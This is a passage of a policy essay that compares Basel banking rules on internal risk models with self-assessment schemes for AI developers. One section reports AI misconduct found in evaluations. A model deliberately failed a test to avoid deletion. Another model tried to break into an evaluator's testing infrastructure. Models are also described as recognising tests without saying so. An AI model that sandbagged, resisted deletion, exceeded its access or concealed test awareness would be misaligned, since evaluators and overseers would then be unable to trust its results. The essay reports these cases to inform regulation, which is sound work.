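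Phasing spreads the cost, but a plan that runs for several years could outlast several generations of AI models. The American sequence of preparation first and relief afterwards is therefore safer, though the developer waits longer for any benefit.

Exemptions for immaterial portfolios are harder to apply to AI. A bank can show that a portfolio is immaterial partly by its share of total lending. But biological misuse can matter even if few users ask about biology, and a developer would need to assess the risk before it could claim that the risk was small. Under a safer exemption in the US rule, a bank could skip a provision for a minor set of exposures if doing so would always produce a higher requirement for each of them. A similar exemption for AI would let a developer skip an assessment if it accepted safeguards that were certain to be stricter than those the assessment would require.

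### Firms that seek no permission

The Committee worried in 2001 that requiring everything at once might set "too high a hurdle" and discourage banks from improving. The American experience partly supports this concern. Herring reports that Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual asked to use the standardised approach instead. But the banks objected less to the coverage requirement than to the regulatory models, which they thought were worse than their own systems, and to US limits on capital savings that foreign rivals did not face. The regulators kept the requirement, although the FDIC's *Key Aspects of the Final Rule on Risk-Based Capital Standards* records that they planned to ask again whether the largest banks should have the simpler option.

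Defenders of completeness argue that the rule still works if a firm stays on the default. They would let a firm self-assess every category or none. Basel II applied the same choice to outside credit ratings. Where a supervisor let banks ignore the ratings and weight all company loans at 100%, each bank had to use ratings "wherever available or not at all". In the AI example, a developer with this choice owes 32 units either way and can no longer get down to 24 by choosing which categories to self-assess.

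If developers can choose between assessing all of their risks themselves and assessing none, the safer firms can still opt in while the more dangerous ones stay out. Suppose one developer's risks need 16 units in total and another's need 48, and the default is 32 for each. The safer developer assesses its own risks and owes 16, while the more dangerous one stays on the default and owes 32. Together they owe 48 units when they need 64. Only requiring both to assess all of their own risks closes this gap, so it matters that the American rule gave its largest banks no choice.

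Herring preferred to set minimum capital by the standardised approach and have supervisors oversee banks' models without letting banks use them to reduce that minimum. An AI regulator could similarly require self-assessments in all four categories and use them only to add obligations. But it would then depend on supervisors to act on bad results, and Herring calls bank supervisors' record of disciplining profitable, apparently healthy banks "dismal".

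## The case for permission in some categories only

A bank with decades of mortgage records may have seen only a handful of large companies default. A firm-wide rule requires the bank to use its own models for both kinds of lending or for neither. Partial permission lets the supervisor use the bank's mortgage model without relying on its guesses about large companies. Either the firm or the regulator could decide which risks the firm assesses itself, and the two versions have different strengths.

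### When the firm chooses

In 2017 the Basel Committee narrowed Basel II's expectation of group-wide coverage to "all holdings within that asset class". A bank that models its mortgages can now leave its credit cards and company loans on the standardised approach permanently. The terms for specialised lending are looser still, so a bank may, for example, model its project finance and keep commodity finance on the supervisor's fixed weights.

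European practice was already close to this. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, drafts detailed rules under EU banking law and advised on the 2017 reforms in 2019. In that advice, it noted that an international review had classed the EU's exemptions from full coverage as a material deviation from Basel, especially the option to leave loans to governments on the default. EU law had also required the EBA to write standards on how fast banks must extend IRB and what they could leave out. In December 2015 the EBA told the European Commission that it had not delivered them. It thought that forcing banks to build models would be costly and, for supervisors, counterproductive, particularly for loans that are hard to model. In 2019 it welcomed the "new philosophy" and recommended dropping the standards, which it had still not written.

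The EU adopted the change in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), usually called CRR3, most of which has applied since January 2025. According to the preamble, the reason was that the financial crisis of 2008–2009 revealed that some banks had used IRB on portfolios with too little data to produce reliable results.

A bank needs data on many loans to estimate a low default probability accurately. Suppose a bank has 200 loans to companies, each with a true default probability of 0.25% a year. Over ten years it should see about five defaults, but it could easily see two or eight. With two it would estimate a probability of 0.10%, and with eight, 0.40%. On the €1 million loan used earlier, the capital requirement under the IRB formula would then be €23,720 or €50,176, compared with €39,576 at the true probability. Chance alone could therefore cut the bank's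 required capital by 40% or raise it by about a quarter. A lender with 200,000 mortgages and the same default probability would expect 5,000 defaults over the same period. If these are independent of one another, chance would usually change the total by less than 2%.

Cost is the other main argument. The EBA points out that IRB requires heavy spending on data, monitoring, and procedures for handling collateral and recovering bad debts. A bank that can choose will spend this money only on classes where it expects the benefits to exceed the cost. Leaving the rest on the standardised approach adds little expense, because the output floor already requires every IRB bank to calculate the standardised figure for all its portfolios.

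The EBA also expected that the new flexibility might persuade banks without IRB to adopt it. It did not discuss small banks separately, but they probably have the most to gain, since the cost of a model does not shrink in proportion to the loans it covers. A savings bank that mostly makes mortgage loans no longer has to pay for a model of its few company loans.

The same argument applies to the AI developer in the running example. At 3 units per assessment, it would not enter a scheme that required all four. Under partial permission, it would spend 3 units to assess manipulation and drop 6 units of precautions that its model doesn't need. The regulator would get one assessment instead of none, and the other three categories would keep their existing 8 units of precautions. Since AI precautions are not interchangeable, dropping the surplus manipulation precautions makes nobody less safe, provided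 the assessment is accurate.

However, the EBA did not expect banks to choose by data quality alone. It predicted that banks at the output floor might keep only the models that saved them the most capital, and might cancel others they had planned. The Basel Committee's example of a partial-use bank can be extended to show why. The bank's risk-weighted assets are 45 in class A and 5 in class B under its own models, and 80 and 32 under the standardised approach. Class C counts as 12 either way:

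| Models the bank uses | Risk-weighted assets before the floor | Floor (72.5% of 124) | Figure that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| A only | 89 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| B only | 97 | 89.9 | 97 |

The bank can scrap its class B model without needing more capital, however good that model is. It would want to keep its class A model even if it were the worse of the two.

The EBA worried that a bank that returned to the default approach might keep using its model internally without the strict standards and supervisory checks, and that the model's quality would then decline. If the bank also stopped collecting the data, it would have to start almost from scratch to qualify again. Partial permission therefore weakens one of the best arguments for IRB, that qualifying for it makes banks measure risk more carefully.

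Because of these incentives, the EBA wanted supervisors to approve every return to the default, and said that banks should not choose where to use IRB in order to minimise capital. CRR3 is more lenient during the transition. Supervisors can oppose a return that amounts to regulatory arbitrage, but the European Parliament and Council state that a lower capital requirement does not by itself show arbitrage. This protects banks whose data really is poor, but it also means that a supervisor who suspects cherry-picking needs further evidence, which the bank is unlikely to volunteer.

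### When the regulator chooses

A regulator can avoid the question of motive by deciding for all firms which risks they may assess themselves. The 2017 reforms also did some of this. When a bank lends to a company in a group with annual revenues above €500 million, it may estimate the company's probability of default but must take the other inputs from the supervisor. The Basel Committee applies the same limit to loans to banks and other financial institutions.

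The European Parliament and Council say that such borrowers seldom default, so banks have few cases for estimating their losses when one does. Banks' estimates had diverged too far as a result. Suppose two banks make the €1 million loan and agree on a 0.25% default probability, but one expects to lose 30% in a default and the other 60%. Under their own estimates, they would need €26,384 and €52,768 of capital. Under the new rules, both must use the supervisor's figure, which the EBA gives as 40% for ordinary unsecured loans to companies, down from 45%. Each then needs about €35,179.

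The Committee no longer permits internal models for shareholdings, although in 2004 it required IRB banks to apply IRB to any material shareholdings. According to the preamble to CRR3, banks usually assess shares from public data that every bank can obtain, so nothing justifies different capital requirements for the same holding. Shares held outside the trading business also make up a very small part of banks' balance sheets, so standardising them does little harm.

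The Committee also withdrew internal models for operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, failed computer systems and legal penalties. Banks had modelled it in so many ways that nobody could compare the results, and the old standardised methods responded too little to risk. The Committee replaced all of these methods with one formula based on a bank's past losses and its business indicator, a measure of the size of its business, but let countries leave out the losses. The EU did so for every bank, so two EU banks with the same business indicator need the same capital for operational risk, even if one has a much worse record of fraud. The results are comparable, but a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by improving its controls.

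All three decisions apply to every bank, whatever its own estimates show, so a bank cannot get relief for holding unusually safe shares or gain by hiding a model that shows its shares are risky. This is an advantage over letting each firm choose, but a limited one, because each bank still decides whether to use models in the classes where they remain available.

An AI regulator could choose which categories of risk to open to self-assessment by comparing the likely error of an assessment with the likely error of the default. Suppose half of all developers need 4 units of precautions against some risk and the other half need 12. A default of 8 units is wrong by 4 units for every developer. Self-assessments wrong by 1 unit would be much better. Self-assessments wrong by 6 units would be worse, since they could leave a developer that needs 12 units with only 6. The regulator should permit self-assessment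 in the first case and forbid it in the second.

The reasoning about shares suggests a way to divide the work within a category. The number of criminal groups looking for hacking tools and the strength of hospitals' network defenses are largely the same whichever developer's model is under review. The regulator could supply common figures for these and let the developer estimate only what its own model adds. That would resemble the foundation version of IRB.

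### Which AI risks developers can measure

AI risk modelling is still in its infancy, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They divide it into setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyber attacks or biological threats, and usually omit some of the steps. Published estimates mostly measure what AI models can do. Touzet and colleagues call such scores inputs to a risk model, because they leave out who would misuse the AI model, against which targets and by what route.

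Cyber misuse is probably the easiest category to measure, because a tester can give a model a computer system to attack and check whether it gets in. Biological misuse is harder. No responsible tester would let a model help someone produce and release a pathogen, so testers can only gather evidence about the earlier steps. For manipulation, a tester can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion that day, but that doesn't show what millions of conversations would do over a year.

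Even the cyber tests can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", makes a model look less capable than it is. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. If it had succeeded unnoticed, it might have received credit for a task it could not do.

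Loss of control is the hardest of the four to assess, because the tester needs to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would outside a test, so the figure does not show that 96% of the results are wrong.

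Anthropic has tried to measure how often such suspicions affect the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) examines the results. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from the company's behavioural audit. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema finds the figure unclear, and criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

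Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognises 80% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then falls in the remaining 20% of runs, where the rate is 5%. If the model recognised 96% of the runs and still misbehaved in 1% overall, the rate in the unrecognised runs would be 25%. These are worst cases, but a tester who doesn't know how awareness changes behaviour cannot rule them out.

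The tester also can't rely on discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS, citing AISI's tests, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

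Other methods reduce the dependence on artificial tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

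On this evidence, a regulator following Basel's reasoning could consider letting developers assess cyber misuse themselves, with common figures for attackers and targets, but should refuse permission for loss of control. Biological misuse and manipulation fall between these, and I don't expect every regulator to classify them the same way. The list of permitted categories would also need regular review, because a method that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's.

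A risk can still be assessed when permission is refused. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with set limits. A regulator could require this for loss of control without allowing the developer to reduce its safeguards if the result is reassuring.

### How demanding the default must be

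Keeping a poorly measured risk on the default protects people only if the default is strict enough. In the running example, the default of 8 units leaves loss of control 2 units short and biological misuse 6 short. Barring self-assessment in those categories would prevent bad estimates from reducing the precautions further, but it would not narrow these gaps.

EU bank rules contain a good precedent and a bad one. When the EU stopped banks from modelling their shareholdings, it also began raising the standard risk weight for shares over five years. For loans to governments, the EBA confirmed that banks would be free to use the standardised approach throughout. That approach gives a weight of 0%, the lowest any model could produce, to loans to an EU member state that are made and funded in that country's own currency. A bank that uses the standardised approach because defaults are too rare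 to model therefore needs no capital against these loans.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI suggests a way to set a stricter default. It requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for the limits of their assessments (Apollo Research, 2026). A regulator could build a similar margin into its default, so that the requirement is highest where measurement is worst. With a default of 14 units for biological misuse, the developer in the example would have enough protection.

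The margin would burden safer developers. A developer whose model needed only 5 units would have to provide 14, and better evidence could not lower that requirement until the regulator reopened the category. Such developers would have good reason to lobby for a lower default. If they succeeded, the regulator would still ban self-assessment but would have lost the protection that justified the ban.

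A strict default can also give developers an incentive to improve their tests. If the default is 14 units, a developer that believes it needs only 5 has an incentive to develop a test good enough to persuade the regulator to allow self-assessment. If the default is 8 and the developer suspects it needs 14, a better test could require 6 more units from it. The developer would then benefit from poor measurement and could cite it as the reason for staying on the default.

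### Risks that a firm can measure but leaves out

Neither data quality nor cost justifies letting a developer leave out a risk it already measures well. Suppose a developer has run thorough cyber tests for its own security team, and they show that its model needs 10 units of safeguards. If it applies for permission to assess only manipulation itself, its cyber requirement stays at the default of 8 units. The developer has already paid for the tests, so all it saves by leaving cyber out is 2 units of safeguards.

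Models good enough for a bank's internal use are sometimes not good enough for regulation, as the EBA's concern about unsupervised models implies. A defender of free choice might say the same of AI developers' tests. But in AI, evidence of danger is often more reliable than evidence of safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended system once, and the tester confirms that it didn't cheat, the tester knows that the model can do it. If it fails a hundred times, it might still succeed with better instructions or tools, or it might be deliberately underperforming. A developer that chooses its own categories will tend to submit the mild results and hold back the severe ones, which are easier to trust.

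The case for leaving out poorly measured risks therefore supports a stricter rule for the others. If a regulator decides that cyber tests are good enough to lower a developer's obligations, the tests should also be good enough to raise those obligations, and a developer with permission in any category should have to use its cyber results. It would still not have to build an unreliable model of loss of control. Since 2017, Basel has forbidden models where the Committee considers them unreliable, but it does not require a bank with equally good models of its mortgages and its company loans to apply for permission to use both.

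## Whether banks chose the portfolios that saved them capital

Basel II expected a European bank that adopted IRB to extend it to nearly all its lending, but many banks stopped partway and stayed there for years. In effect, they had partial use long before the Basel Committee endorsed it, so their records are evidence of how banks choose which loans to model. The records are consistent with cherry-picking but don't prove it. Banks' capital requirements fell most when they modelled their first loans, and modelling the last ones saved little or no capital. But most researchers have seen only totals for whole banks, and a bank that simply modelled the loans it had good data on could produce the same totals.

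### Roll-outs that stalled

National supervisors decided how long a roll-out could take. In Germany, a bank needed roughly half of its exposures under IRB to start and 92% to finish, and Schlam and Woyand report that supervisors usually allowed about five years. Britain's initial policy gave a bank three years from first using IRB to reduce the share of its portfolio on the standardised approach to 15% or less. But the International Monetary Fund reported in 2011 that the major British banks had between 67% and 89% of their portfolios under IRB (quoted in Schlam and Woyand).

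Britain had adopted IRB in 2007, so a bank that began immediately should have reached 85% by about 2010. The bank with 67% coverage still had 33% of its portfolio on the standardised approach, more than double the 15% limit. The range doesn't show how many banks missed the target or when each of them started, and supervisors may have held up some models that banks wanted to use. But the range suggests that British supervisors did not strictly enforce the limit, so a bank that wanted to leave out its most expensive portfolios had time to do it.

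### Savings came early

Schlam and Woyand assembled one of the largest records of these roll-outs. They collected by hand, from the annual reports and risk disclosures of 386 large banks, the percentage of each bank's loans under IRB in each year from 2007 to 2016. About 170 of the banks used IRB at some point. The sample includes 25 American banks, whose coverage could only be 0% or 100% because the American rule required banks to adopt IRB all at once. European banks that adopted IRB typically started with about 60% of their loans.

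The study compares coverage with density, which is a bank's risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. At the average density of 50%, a bank with €100 billion of assets would have €50 billion of risk-weighted assets.

Coverage and density can influence each other. For instance, a bank with a high standardised requirement has more reason to extend IRB quickly. Schlam and Woyand therefore predicted each bank's coverage from its coverage in earlier years, which this year's density cannot have affected. They also controlled for the previous year's density, the bank's size, profitability and business model, and the economic conditions and strictness of supervision in its country.

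When they assumed that every point of coverage had the same effect, they found lower density at higher coverage, though the effect was not statistically significant in the full sample. The pattern was clearer when they let the effect change partway through the roll-out. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen level of coverage and tried three such levels. The table gives the estimated change in density, in percentage points, when a bank brings another 10% of its loans under IRB:

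| Coverage at which the lines meet | Effect below that level | Effect above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.95 | +0.99 |
| 60% | −0.76 | +1.30 |
| 70% | −0.66 | +1.98 |

Schlam and Woyand thought 60% fitted best, because a smoothed plot of their data bends there. On that estimate, a bank with €100 billion of assets that goes from 40% to 50% coverage reduces its risk-weighted assets by €760 million and its required capital by about €61 million in the same year. If it goes from 70% to 80%, its required capital rises by about €104 million that year. About 80% of one year's density carries over to the next in this model, so a lasting change in coverage would eventually have roughly five times the effect.

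They also fitted a curve, which does not require choosing a meeting point. Its coefficients imply that density is lowest at about 48% coverage in the full sample and at about 78% among IRB banks alone. IRB banks averaged 73% coverage, so on the second estimate the average IRB bank was close to the level at which its requirement would be lowest. This would be expected if banks stopped adding coverage when it no longer saved them capital, although the average may include banks that stopped for other reasons.

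The samples differ more at the end of the roll-out. Going from the lowest point of the curve to full coverage adds about 5 points to density in the full sample, but only 1.3 among IRB banks alone. The full sample is a poorer guide to what a European bank would face if it finished its roll-out, because it includes banks that never used IRB and the American banks, which had no choice about what to model. When Schlam and Woyand dropped the American banks but kept the European banks that didn't use IRB, the bend in the curve was no longer statistically significant.

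The evidence that the first portfolios saved capital is therefore stronger than the evidence that the last ones would have raised capital requirements. *Banks' internal credit risk models* (2023), Schlam and Woyand's short summary of their paper, is more cautious on this point than the paper itself. It reports that later steps often reduced requirements only slightly compared with the standardised approach, or not at all. A bank would still have little reason to finish, because each further model costs money to build and maintain.

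The main pattern held when Schlam and Woyand repeated the analysis with a simpler method based on changes within each bank, and on five shorter periods, including 2007 to 2009 and 2014 to 2016. Some results lost statistical significance in the shorter periods. The pattern also held when they allowed for mergers, which affected 131 of the banks, and for the European Central Bank's stricter supervision of the largest banks from 2014.

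Density is a rough measure. Risk-weighted assets also cover trading losses and operational risk, so a bank can lower its density by closing a trading desk without modelling another loan. This probably doesn't distort the comparison much. *The credibility of European banks' risk-weighted capital* (Bruno, Nocera and Resti, 2014) found that credit risk made up 84% of risk-weighted assets in a sample of the 50 largest European banks from 2008 to 2012. Banks that used IRB heavily for their company and retail loans had lower risk weights, both overall and for credit risk alone.

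### Banks that moved slowly

If banks were choosing portfolios to save capital, those that stopped early should have saved at least as much as those that kept going. Schlam and Woyand looked for banks whose coverage stayed low and grew slowly for at least two years, for example at most 50% coverage, growing by no more than 10 percentage points a year. They found 45 such banks, about a quarter of those that used IRB, and compared them with banks that expanded coverage faster but had similar size, risk, business and conditions.

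Slow banks' costs grew about 9 percentage points a year more slowly than those of their five closest counterparts, and their risk-weighted assets fell about 3 points a year faster. Across seven ways of matching the banks, the gap in cost growth ranged from 4 to 9 points and was statistically significant in five. The gap in risk-weighted assets ranged from 3 to 4 points and was significant in four, two of them only by a lenient standard.

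The cost result is less informative than it looks. Banks don't publish what they spend on IRB, so Schlam and Woyand used "other operating expenses", which include consultants, lawyers and computer systems but also much that is unrelated to risk models. Slower growth in annual costs also doesn't mean a lower total. A bank that spreads €50 million of spending on models over ten years instead of five has lower annual costs but saves only the interest.

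The slow banks' risk-weighted assets fell faster even though they were modelling less of their lending, which is harder to explain without some selection. But these banks had higher densities than the fast banks before they adopted IRB, and Schlam and Woyand acknowledge that this left them more to save. A bank with an average risk weight of 70% has more room for a large early cut than one at 40%, whichever portfolios it starts with.

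The definition of a slow bank is also somewhat arbitrary, so the authors tried others. When they lowered the coverage thresholds by 10 points, the cost gap became significant in six of the seven comparisons and the gap in risk-weighted assets in all seven. The results were similar but slightly weaker when they instead counted a bank as slow if it had at least five years to complete its roll-out and never reached 90% coverage.

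### Other reasons to stop

None of these figures shows which loans a bank left out. Two banks could each model 70% of their lending and cut their density from 60% to 45%. One might have a good model of its remaining company loans but withhold it from the supervisor because using it would raise the bank's capital requirement. The other might have left loans out because it had just bought a foreign lender with no usable default records. Their coverage and density would be identical, so a study of bank totals could not distinguish them.

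Schlam and Woyand concede that a bank may have left its roll-out unfinished for an innocent reason, either because the remaining portfolios were hard to model or because supervisors refused to approve the models needed to finish. Neither reason can be ruled out for any particular bank in the sample. Refusals alone would not produce large savings at the start of a roll-out unless supervisors tended to approve models that lowered capital. Poor data could produce them, but only if the loans with good data were also the ones on which IRB saved the most.

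That overlap exists. Bruno and colleagues expected company and retail loans to bring the largest capital savings under IRB. Most loans to other banks already had good external ratings, so the standardised approach required little capital for them. Loans to governments had a zero risk weight, so they offered no saving, and they had too few defaults to model. A bank would therefore leave them on the standardised approach whichever motive it had.

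The order in which banks applied IRB to their loans doesn't separate the two motives either. *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 large European banks from 2008 to 2014. Banks with IRB used it for 67% of their credit exposures on average, and typically applied it first, and most extensively, to company loans. These loans offered some of the largest capital savings. They are also the loans for which a bank's private knowledge adds most, because companies differ in ways that a fixed weight cannot reflect. A bank concerned only with measuring risk well could therefore have started with them too.

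Dal Borgo's study of Mexican banks' deposit models offers clearer evidence of a financial motive. According to Schlam and Woyand's summary, the 2022 version found that banks adopted a deposit model when the capital it saved justified the cost. But those banks were deciding whether to use a single model, not how many to use, so the result doesn't show which loans a European bank would leave out of its models.

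Supervisors' own incentives may also have affected coverage. In the 2014 study, Bruno and colleagues found that banks had more of their loans under IRB in countries where the banking industry was larger relative to the economy and more concentrated in a few banks. These two features accounted for most of the difference in coverage between comparable banks in different countries. Bruno and colleagues interpret both as signs of lobbying power. If they are right, some banks had high coverage because their supervisors found it hard to refuse them, and others had low coverage because their supervisors were stricter. However, supervisors in a country with a few very large banks may also have more experience of IRB, which would let them approve models faster.

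Finally, coverage is a share of lending, so it can change even when a bank makes no decision about its models. A column on the economics site VoxEU reports that banks that used IRB more extensively reduced their company lending more between 2008 and 2014, or increased it less. Suppose a bank has €60 billion of modelled company loans and €40 billion of loans on the standardised approach. If it cuts the company loans to €40 billion, its coverage falls from 60% to 50%, and it may look like a bank whose roll-out has stalled.

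### Separating selection from understated risk

A bank can have a low density because it models only its safest loans, or because it models all its loans and understates their risk. Several researchers have tried to separate these causes, usually because they wanted to detect understatement and needed to exclude the effect of partial coverage.

Cannata, Casellina and Guidi (2012), in *Inside the labyrinth of Basel risk-weighted assets*, broke down the differences in risk-weighted assets among Italian banks. A large part came from the kinds of business the banks did and how much of it was under IRB. Two banks with the same loans and equally honest models can therefore report quite different totals because one is further along in moving its loans to IRB. The breakdown does not show why some banks had more of their business under IRB than others.

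Ferri and Pesic (2017), in *Bank regulatory arbitrage via risk weighted assets dispersion*, drew a similar distinction for 239 European banks between 2007 and 2013. They argue that dividing risk-weighted assets by total assets, as some studies do, tends to make the savings from a roll-out look like manipulation. They divided by exposure at default instead, which let them account for the roll-out. They still found signs of manipulation, with more at banks on the advanced version of IRB, which estimate more of the inputs themselves.

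Ferri and Pesic correctly call the savings from a roll-out lawful, but banks could still have chosen the order to suit themselves. A bank with an approved plan could start with its most profitable portfolio and delay the costly ones without breaking any rule. Ferri and Pesic's method removes the effect of coverage to make manipulation easier to detect, so it cannot show whether that coverage resulted from selective adoption.

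Understated risk is easier to test for, because researchers can compare a bank's estimate with what happened or with another bank's estimate. If a bank estimates that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 0.5% chance of default, about 50 should default in an average year. If 80 default year after year, the estimate was too low. According to Schlam and Woyand's summary, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that internal models significantly underestimated actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under IRB than on those under the standardised approach, which suggests that they knew the IRB loans were riskier than their models implied.

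Plosser and Santos (2018) used American syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan. The banks all face the same chance of default, so their estimates of it should be close. According to Schlam and Woyand's account, banks with little capital were more likely to bias their estimates to improve their capital ratios. Berg and Koziol (2017) found that German banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for comparable loans.

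These findings concern estimation bias in loans that already have a model, not the choice of which loans to model. But they make the evidence from bank totals harder to interpret. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that density was lower once supervisors had approved the banks for IRB, even after allowing for the types of loans they held. Part of the early fall in density that Schlam and Woyand observed could therefore come from optimistic estimates rather than from which portfolios banks chose to model.

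But optimistic estimates alone would not easily explain why the savings faded. A bank that could understate risk wherever it liked would save capital on its last portfolios as well as its first. Either banks had less freedom to be optimistic about the later portfolios, or those portfolios were so risky that even favourable estimates would save little capital. If the second explanation is right, banks had good financial reasons to leave those portfolios until last.

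### What partial coverage did to risk management

The Basel Committee also hoped that IRB would improve risk management, and Schlam and Woyand tested whether wider coverage helped, using only banks that had adopted IRB. They first looked at the share of non-performing loans, those on which borrowers had fallen seriously behind, which averaged 5.6% across the whole sample. A 10-point increase in coverage was associated with a decrease in that share of about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points in the same year. The result was only weakly significant in two of the three groups of banks.

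The second measure was a bank's non-performing loans in one year minus the money it had set aside for bad loans the year before, both as a share of lending. A smaller gap is supposed to mean that the bank foresaw its losses better. The gap narrowed as coverage rose, and the result was strongly significant in every group. But the average gap was 5.1%, almost as large as the average for non-performing loans. The two measures are therefore nearly the same, and a bank could narrow the gap just by having fewer bad loans, without predicting them any better.

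The authors treat these results as tentative. They allowed for how much risk each bank took, but a bank that makes safer loans for some other reason could still appear to manage its risks better. *Internally-Assessed Bank Capital Requirements and Loan Portfolio Spreads* (Mascia, 2023) gives some reason for doubt. Using data on 2,191 banks in 40 high-income countries up to 2016, it found that IRB reduced capital requirements, but only partial evidence that loan quality improved with it. Banks that relied more on IRB also earned wider margins on their loans, so they did not pass all their savings on to borrowers.

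There is better evidence that wider coverage makes a bank's reported risk more informative to outsiders. In the 2026 study, Bruno and colleagues compared each bank's density with fluctuations in the market value of its assets, inferred from its share price. Across all the banks, the two were unrelated. Among banks with IRB, those whose assets fluctuated more also had higher densities, and the link was stronger among those that modelled more of their exposures. It was strongest where banks used the advanced version for company loans, and it held even among banks with relatively little capital, which have the most reason to understate their risks.

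So internal models can lower a bank's average risk weight too far and still rank banks by risk better than fixed weights do. This weakens the argument that banks adopted IRB only for the savings. It also means that leaving a portfolio on the standardised approach can be a drawback even when the bank's total capital is adequate, because investors and supervisors learn less about that portfolio.

Partial use could reduce what banks learn overall, depending on which banks respond to it. In their summary for the Bundesbank, Schlam and Woyand expect it to weaken the benefits of modelling at banks that would otherwise have modelled everything. They also expect it to attract banks that had used only the standardised approach, and to improve those banks' risk management. Their data cannot show which group is larger, because banks in those years were still expected to roll out models fully.

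### What a test by portfolio would need

None of these samples extends beyond 2016, and the European rules that openly permit a choice by asset class have applied only since January 2025. The samples cover banks that were supposed to finish a roll-out but stayed partway through it. Some may have avoided choosing too openly because their supervisors could object, in which case the new rules would lead to more selection than the old data suggest. Or the banks that wanted to leave out costly portfolios may already have done so, in which case the new rules would change little.

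To test for selective adoption directly, a researcher would need every portfolio's capital requirement under both the standardised approach and an honest internal estimate, including portfolios the bank never submitted for approval. Banks that adopted selectively would tend to leave out well-measured portfolios whose internal figure was higher than the standardised one. The researcher would also need the supervisor's records of which models it had rejected.

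The output floor provides only half of this, because it doesn't require banks to calculate an internal figure for the loans they leave out. In the Basel Committee's example, class C counts as 12 under the standardised approach. If the bank's internal estimate were 8, it would be passing up a saving, perhaps because a model would cost too much. With an estimate of 20, the bank would have a reason to keep class C on the standardised approach.

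## Whether AI developers have a similar choice and a reason to use it

Banks can choose which asset classes to cover with internal models. They have a reason to choose selectively because their own estimate can replace a stricter default, and the capital this saves can be worth more than the model costs. As of December 2026, the laws on the most capable AI models give developers little opportunity to do the same, because they mostly fix the risks that developers must cover and rarely set a stricter default that a developer could avoid with a good result. The EU AI Act offers a clearer way to avoid a stricter default, but for products such as recruitment software rather than for the models themselves.

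### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts many products by their use. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and a system for a listed use is high-risk by default. Its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee it.

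Article 6(3) lets the provider avoid these duties if it finds that its system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work a person has already completed, it detects patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing human review, or it does preparatory work for a later assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must document its finding before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

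Suppose a company sells two recruitment tools, one that flags duplicate applications and one that ranks candidates. It can document that the first performs a narrow procedural task and drop the high-risk duties for it, but it can't do the same for the second, which profiles people. This meets all the conditions for selective adoption, because the company chooses product by product, a favourable finding reduces its duties, and documenting that finding probably costs much less than complying in full.

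The choice is still less harmful than the one banks have, because an unfavourable finding can't raise the provider's duties above the default. A provider that finds its ranking tool dangerous keeps the duties it already had. As with the default of 14 units in the running example, an accurate assessment can remove only unneeded precautions. The greater danger is estimation bias. For instance, a provider might describe its ranking tool as mere preparation for a recruiter's decision. National authorities can re-examine the classification later and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

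The default is reversed for products outside the list, which carry no high-risk duties. Article 6 does not require a company to call its unlisted product high-risk, even if the company privately concludes that the product is dangerous. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but the company gains nothing by suggesting its own.

Article 43 determines who checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied technical standards or specifications recognised by the EU can either check the system itself, which the Act calls internal control, or hire an outside body. A provider that has not fully applied them must use an outside body. In the other seven listed areas, the provider always does the check itself.

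A company with two biometric products could therefore pay for an outside certificate for the product whose buyers want one and check the other itself, through internal control. Both products must meet the same requirements, so internal control avoids only the fee, the wait and the chance that an outside assessor finds a fault. That chance is greatest for a weak product, so its maker has the most to gain from internal control.

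Nobody yet knows how providers will use either option, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Whether these articles apply also depends on a system's intended purpose, and no developer lists helping users design pathogens as a purpose of its chatbot.

### The risks that laws on frontier models cover

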